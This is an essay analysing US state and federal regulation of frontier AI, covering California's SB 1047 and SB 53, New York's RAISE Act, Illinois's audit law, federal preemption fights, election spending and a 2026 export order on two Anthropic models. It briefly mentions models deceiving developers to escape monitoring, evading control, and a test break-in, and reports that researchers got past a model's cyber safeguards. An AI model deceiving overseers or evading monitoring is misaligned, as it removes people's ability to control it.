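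The attorney general could seek penalties if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If the training computation cost $100 million, the first penalty could reach $10 million.

The bill's supporters included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules for frontier models, which Congress has still not done.

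Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but the obvious remedy would have been to cover more models. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. The size test therefore probably did not decide the veto.

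He also complained that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Judging a system by its use makes sense for a hiring program, but much less for a model that might help someone build a weapon, or for one that breaks into another company's servers during a test, before any customer has decided how to use it.

Newsom's best argument against SB 1047 was that the state needed more evidence first. In 2024 there had been no serious accident of the kind the bill was meant to prevent, and courts would have had to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk without any agreed tests. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report for his next bill. But in November 2026 a second group of Newsom's experts recommended compulsory independent testing and a proven ability to shut models down, and SB 1047 had contained versions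 of both. Newsom can reasonably say that the accidents of 2026 changed the evidence, although the bill was meant to put safeguards in place before any accidents.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto. The bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)* (Silberman and Craig, 2025) contrasts the act's focus on transparency with the compulsory audits and "kill switch" of the 2024 proposals. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

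The two bills differ most in how they treat a model that its own developer considers dangerous. SB 1047 would have prohibited the developer from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable. SB 53 does not prohibit the release, but it requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether to release a model.

The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its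 developer's or user's control.

Large developers have to review their frameworks every year. They can still loosen them, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of any material change.

Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. In the report, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can black out trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

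Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, subject to the high thresholds above. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

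Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights until someone was hurt, even if the model was the best in the world. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law also did not cover the OpenAI break-in of July 2026, and that Wiener thinks this omission was a mistake.

The whistleblower rules are stronger. A developer may not punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who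 used it. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over the publishing and reporting duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could be fined $1.5 billion. SB 53 probably relies more on companies' fear of being publicly found to have misled people than on their fear of the fine.

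### New York's RAISE Act

In his signing statement, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before she would sign it. In her December 2025 memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The state Senate passed the agreed amendments 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki.

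The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. They define a large developer by the same $500 million in revenue and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState notes that legislators had earlier removed a duty to hire outside auditors.

New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and unlike California it will have a dedicated regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, will run the law and can write further rules, including extra reporting duties. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office may matter more than the penalties. Its staff would be responsible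 for noticing missing information, and it could require that information by regulation, whereas California's legislature has to pass a new law to correct a bad definition.

### The Illinois audit law

The Illinois law is SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; the law firm Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July, but WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) covered the signing in Chicago on the 6th. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling. According to MeriTalk, the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5.

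Illinois follows the California template but also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. No other state requires this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in 2028, two years later than those in SB 1047 would have. If an auditor checks whether a company has followed a framework that the company wrote, a cautious developer with an ambitious framework may fail while a careless one with a vague framework passes.

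The deadline for incident reports is less certain. Before the governor signed the bill, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported a deadline of 72 hours and advised companies to check that figure against the text.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | Reportedly 72 hours |
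| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

### SB 53's first eleven months

Only California's law has been in force long enough to judge, and there is little public evidence about it. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any. The state has good security reasons to keep the individual reports secret, but it could have published a count earlier.

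The main visible result is a set of documents, such as the SB 53 framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Most large developers already had frameworks of some kind, so the law changed the frameworks' legal status more than their content.

An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on the wording of a developer's own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute would have ended there if the framework were voluntary, but SB 53 lets the attorney general take it to court. California does not appear to have collected any penalty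 under the law, and no developer seems to have challenged the law in court.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The claim goes well beyond a failure to publish or report something, and developers may learn more about the cost of an accident from the result than from SB 53's penalties.

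California has also started to build an AI auditing profession. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state accredit independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires developers to get an audit, though having one may reduce their liability. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or use anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

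On 18 November, Newsom's experts recommended that California shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 48 hours, protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, and set the baseline safety standards that companies now write for themselves. Their recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports, cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. The experts also suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The proposals go to the legislature, which returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on them.

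### Models trained with less than 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that call the reach of SB 53 into question. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a reply to OpenAI's proposal for pacing AI development and was not about state law. In it, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

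In early 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many of those models evidently stayed below the threshold anyway. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. A model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would then need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, so a threshold that was right in 2024 would soon miss most of the models it was meant to cover.

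Whether a particular model escapes depends on its total, since the statute also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Take a base model that used 7 × 10^25 operations, followed by 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning:

7 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25 operations

This model is just under the threshold. If the developer improves it with another 2 × 10^25 operations and releases it as a new version, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, even though no single stage reached 10^26.

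Counting the later stages of training makes sense because they can add a good deal of ability. According to Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. But a model is still not covered if its total training compute is below the threshold. If Kaplan's compute figure covers all stages of training, as its wording suggests, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law. If it leaves out reinforcement learning, some of them may be.

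A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, whether or not it releases the model. Kaplan wrote about "most" of the released models, so Anthropic very probably has at least one model above the threshold and still counts as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a framework, but the framework and the transparency reports have to cover only its frontier models. Under the statute, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents with smaller models.

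The whistleblower chapter is broader because it protects employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic dangers from any of the developer's foundation models, however much compute was used to train them. An Anthropic safety researcher could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger from a model on which the company has no duty to report. Anthropic publishes safety information about its smaller models anyway, but doing so is once again voluntary.

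The New York and Illinois laws follow much the same template, so they probably have the same gap. The EU's gap is smaller because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It could propose a lower threshold, but that would also become outdated. Kaplan would rather judge finished models by a combination of their abilities, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building new AI. These criteria are closer to the danger itself, but a developer could not know before training whether the law would apply. A simpler solution would be to extend the reporting duties to every foundation model of a large frontier developer, as the whistleblower chapter in effect already does. Companies would have to write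 some reports on harmless models, but that seems worthwhile to avoid missing the dangerous ones.

### What a state can do about a national product

A state can set conditions for companies that do business there, and a developer is unlikely to build one model for Illinois and another for Indiana. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues see the Illinois law as another piece of a patchwork. The first description is more accurate for frontier safety, since a company can satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point, such as by reporting incidents within 72 hours everywhere and hiring one auditor.

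California has more power than New York or Illinois because so many AI developers are based there. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these developers could not move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that California can legislate faster than Congress because its governor and legislature broadly agree. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to new rules than Congress is.

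The Constitution limits states' power to restrict interstate trade, but less strictly than companies sometimes suggest. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. Free speech protections may be a more serious problem for disclosure laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about a product and its tests, which is easier to defend, but a company might object to being made to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk.

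An emergency shutdown order would test these limits. An order from California requiring a San Francisco company to switch off a model only for Californian users would do little to stop the model from attacking computers over the internet from a Texas data centre. An order to switch it off everywhere would protect people much better, but it would also cut off customers in the other 49 states and give the company a stronger case in court.

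State regulation has limits. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and it does not count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk. California can't negotiate a slowdown with China, and it would have trouble collecting a penalty from a foreign company that has no business in the state and releases its weights for anyone to download. It also can't stop Congress from displacing its law, which the FRONTIER Act could do. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes that act as a federal version of the California and New York framework.

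## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress have tried to pass a ban on state AI laws since May 2025 and have failed each time. Their first attempt came before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law. The White House has meanwhile tried to restrain the states without Congress.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the bill included a ten-year ban on state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce. The ban exempted laws with criminal penalties. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that general laws could also apply if they treated AI like comparable products without AI. A state could have used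 its ordinary fraud law against a chatbot company but could not have enforced a law written specifically for AI developers. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) examines state laws that the ban could have voided in five areas, including children's online safety and governments' own use of AI.

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. But under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a reconciliation bill can't contain measures that are mainly about something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban so that only states that suspended their AI laws could get additional federal broadband funding. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. However, 40 state attorneys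 general and 17 Republican governors opposed it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that would have exempted some laws on child safety and AI imitations of musicians. Critics pointed out that even these laws could have lost their exemption if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn backed out and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025.

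The vote exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted for the deletion after his compromise collapsed, and the one vote against it came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) note in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Cruz thought the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes preemption, also warns against reading the result as near-unanimous opposition and attributes the defeat to how Cruz had to write the ban to satisfy the budget rules.

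That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes them circulating new language. But the defence bill, unlike a budget bill, needs support from both parties in the Senate, and the final version left preemption out. In March 2026 the leaders hoped to add it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

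### What an executive order can do

After the attempt through the defence bill failed, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't itself preempt a state law, because that power belongs to Congress rather than the executive branch, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

A president can still tell officials to use the powers they already have. In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a $42.45 billion broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed, and agencies would consider similar conditions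 on other grants.

The FTC also had to explain when its ban on deceiving customers overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's assignment is the most direct threat to the frontier laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. But the FCC mainly regulates communications networks, and it would need authority from Congress to impose such a standard.

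Trump also asked two advisers to draft a federal law, and told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal and don't restrict which state laws the task force may challenge in court.

### What happened to the lawsuits and the money

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. Its first test was a Colorado law requiring developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring. On 9 April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the department joined the case two weeks later. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, xAI argued that the law restricted its freedom of speech and regulated business outside Colorado. The department argued that the law violated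 the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it did not count using AI to increase diversity as discrimination.

Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for now, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports. In May, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law once, in August 2025, months before Trump's order. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that used the Colorado law as its example of a preempted law, although the state had already repealed it, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A policy statement only gives an agency's view of the law, which courts don't have to accept.

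The department then supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn photographs of people into nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the history of the case. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not say whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

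So neither case has tested whether the administration's legal arguments are sound, and neither concerns frontier safety. The equal protection argument would be of little use against California's SB 53, because a duty to report a dangerous model doesn't treat people differently by race or sex. Free speech is the most likely ground for attacking a transparency law like SB 53, and Trump's order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information.

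Action on the threat to withhold money has been delayed because the Commerce Department's list, due on 11 March 2026, had still not been published in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The FCC's 90 days begin only when the list is published. About $21 billion of the broadband money was left in September, and the guidance on how states may spend it will have to identify which states are excluded because of their AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026)).

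The sums are large enough to influence a state. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million left for purposes other than building networks, more than ten times what it received for construction. But the delay holds up this money for every state, including those with no AI laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) describes a letter in which senators from both parties complained about the delay.

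The order did not much deter state legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. New York and Illinois completed their frontier laws after the order. The order may still have discouraged legislators from writing some bills, which these counts would not show. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a frontier safety bill in 2026 but plans to bring it back in the next session, according to Keith.

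### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative proposal Trump had asked for, a four-page framework with no legal force. It would leave states free to enforce general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection, and to decide where data centres go. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the framework, states also shouldn't penalise developers for what other people do illegally with their products.

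A federal law that barred states from regulating the development of AI, but not its use, would override the frontier laws. It could void most of SB 53, because safety frameworks and incident reports concern how a company builds and controls its model, while leaving a state's deepfake law alone. The federal framework also recommended relying on existing agencies rather than a new AI regulator, and expressed scepticism about detailed rules. States would thus have lost their power over frontier developers without a comparable federal law to replace it.

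House Republican leaders immediately endorsed the framework, and Blackburn called it a roadmap. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thought it lacked "strong accountability for AI companies". Republican states could also lose some of their own laws. Texas prohibits developing AI that encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes, and the law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat thought a federal law based on the framework might override parts of the Texas code, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

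### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a single national rule argue that complying with many different state laws is costly. Sam Altman told Cruz in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade association CCIA, worries that states will define AI products differently, leaving companies unsure which of their services each law covers. Rules can also conflict. Keith reports that Schruers gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He expects small firms to suffer most and some to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

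Another reasonable argument for federal law is that California's legislature can in practice set rules for people in Ohio, who never elected it. This applies especially to risks that cross state borders, such as large cyberattacks. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks of that kind.

The best argument against preemption is that if Congress removes state laws first and then fails to agree on a replacement, frontier developers will have no binding American rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which is broadly sympathetic to preemption, described the main objection to the moratorium as "you can't preempt something with nothing". Blackburn made much the same point in the Senate when she said that states had protected children and performers while Congress had failed to act. A temporary ban on state laws has the same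 problem for as long as it lasts, and Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI".

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests a way to get most of the benefits of uniformity without a ban on state laws. Congress would copy the strongest protections that states have adopted, and courts would set aside state rules only where they directly conflicted with federal law. Companies would have one demanding standard that satisfied most states. They would still face some uncertainty, because a state could add duties later and courts would have to decide whether these conflicted with federal law.

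### How much of the patchwork concerns frontier models

Companies and officials cite large figures for the "patchwork" of state AI laws. States had nearly 100 AI laws in July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more bills pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. By July 2026, legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Most bills never pass, so the 2026 figure reflects legislators' interest more than companies' duties.

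Very few of these laws concern frontier safety. When the Senate voted on the moratorium, none of the nearly 100 laws was a frontier safety law, because California did not enact the first, SB 53, until that September. Three states now have one. Slaughter and May's list of important state laws mostly covers other subjects, such as chatbots in Idaho and Nebraska, hiring in Illinois, privacy in Virginia and deepfakes in Washington. In addition to the three frontier safety laws, a few others affect how companies build models, including the Texas prohibition and Minnesota's ban on nude images.

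The three frontier laws are also very similar. Suppose, for illustration, that each costs a developer $2 million a year to follow. The total would be $6 million, or at most 1.2% of revenue for any company subject to the heavier duties, which start at $500 million in revenue. If all 50 states passed laws different enough to cost $2 million each, the total would be $100 million, or up to 20% of revenue. Companies have good reason to fear that outcome, but it has not happened yet.

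A company that sells hiring software or companion chatbots across the country therefore does face a patchwork of state laws, though the problem is mostly hypothetical for a frontier developer's safety team. This makes preemption awkward for its supporters, because replacing only the frontier laws would leave nearly all of the patchwork in place, while removing the whole patchwork would mean overriding the laws on children and deepfakes that many Republicans want to keep.

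### Campaign money

Both sides took the dispute into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future, a network started in August 2025, wants a light federal framework instead of state rules. Its main donors are Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, whose network is often described as the safety advocates' side, supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of that network, came from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta set up a third committee, partly to oppose state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

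The fundraising and spending totals are uncertain. Leading the Future said its network raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee told the Federal Election Commission that it had directly raised only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The network also includes a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million.

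| Candidate | Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's RAISE Act | House, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8 million against; Public First: $15 million for | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, North Carolina | House, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for | Won |
| Scott Wiener, author of California's SB 53 | House | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
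| Jared Moskowitz, Florida | House, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for | Won |
| Darline Graham, South Carolina | Senate, general election | Leading the Future and a linked committee: $4.8 million for | Lost |

Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These results are weak evidence of which group was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis of election filings by The Intercept, as reported by HR NEWS. Advertising may have more effect in primaries because few people vote in them, but the networks also cut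 back as the public turned against the industry.

Even the industry's best-known success, Bores's defeat, is hard to interpret. His supporters at Public First spent almost twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future and he still lost, so the industry's spending alone can't explain the result. The victory also had a downside for Leading the Future, which lost a planned $25 million donation when Brockman cancelled it after protests from OpenAI's employees.

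Winning candidates also don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Many of its advertisements also avoided the subject. One for Chris Gober in Texas praised technology investment without mentioning AI, so his victory isn't evidence of what voters thought about preemption.

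Money may matter more for blocking laws than for passing them, since a few allies in the right committee or in the Senate can stop a bill. Election results don't measure this influence or show which bills legislators dropped because they feared a well-funded opponent. But campaign money can't explain why the first attempt at preemption failed, because Leading the Future was not formed until a month after the Senate's vote.

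### How the dispute holds up safety rules

Some federal safety duties have support from people who disagree about almost everything else in AI regulation. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory requirements, Anthropic funds candidates who want them, and the Illinois audit law passed with very few votes against it. But supporters of preemption want to offer safety duties in exchange for it, and they would have less to bargain with if Congress passed the duties separately. Defenders of state law fear that once states have lost their powers, Congress will have little reason to strengthen weak federal rules.

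The House discussion draft of June 2026 would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits, and would place a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Key members of both parties attacked the draft within days. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to rule out preemption altogether.

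Preemption is probably only part of the explanation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, the same month Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". Some opponents would presumably resist new duties even if nobody proposed to preempt state law.

The Democrats' victory in November makes a broad override unlikely, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Cantwell, who with Blackburn led the fight against the moratorium, is in line to chair the Senate committee that handles AI. A federal floor would meet the states' main objection but give companies much less of the uniformity they wanted in return for accepting new duties. Senate Democrats will still need a few Republican votes, and those Republicans may ask for some preemption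 in exchange.

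## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, while Congress was debating preemption, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a government licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

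### Eighteen days of controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and fixing security flaws. Soon after the release, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

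| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m.; Anthropic switches both models off that night |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce officials |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners |
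| 30 June | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 generally |

Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who might have helped to fix the problem.

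On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials knew who would use it. Lutnick lifted the other controls four days later, and in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

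### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter described no specific danger. It cited rules on technology that foreign military intelligence services might use, and Reuters reported that the department was worried about such services in China and Russia, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

David Sacks gave the fullest public explanation. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that people could get past Fable's safeguards and get help with a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*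 (Lawrence, 2026). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that withdrawing models for this reason would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

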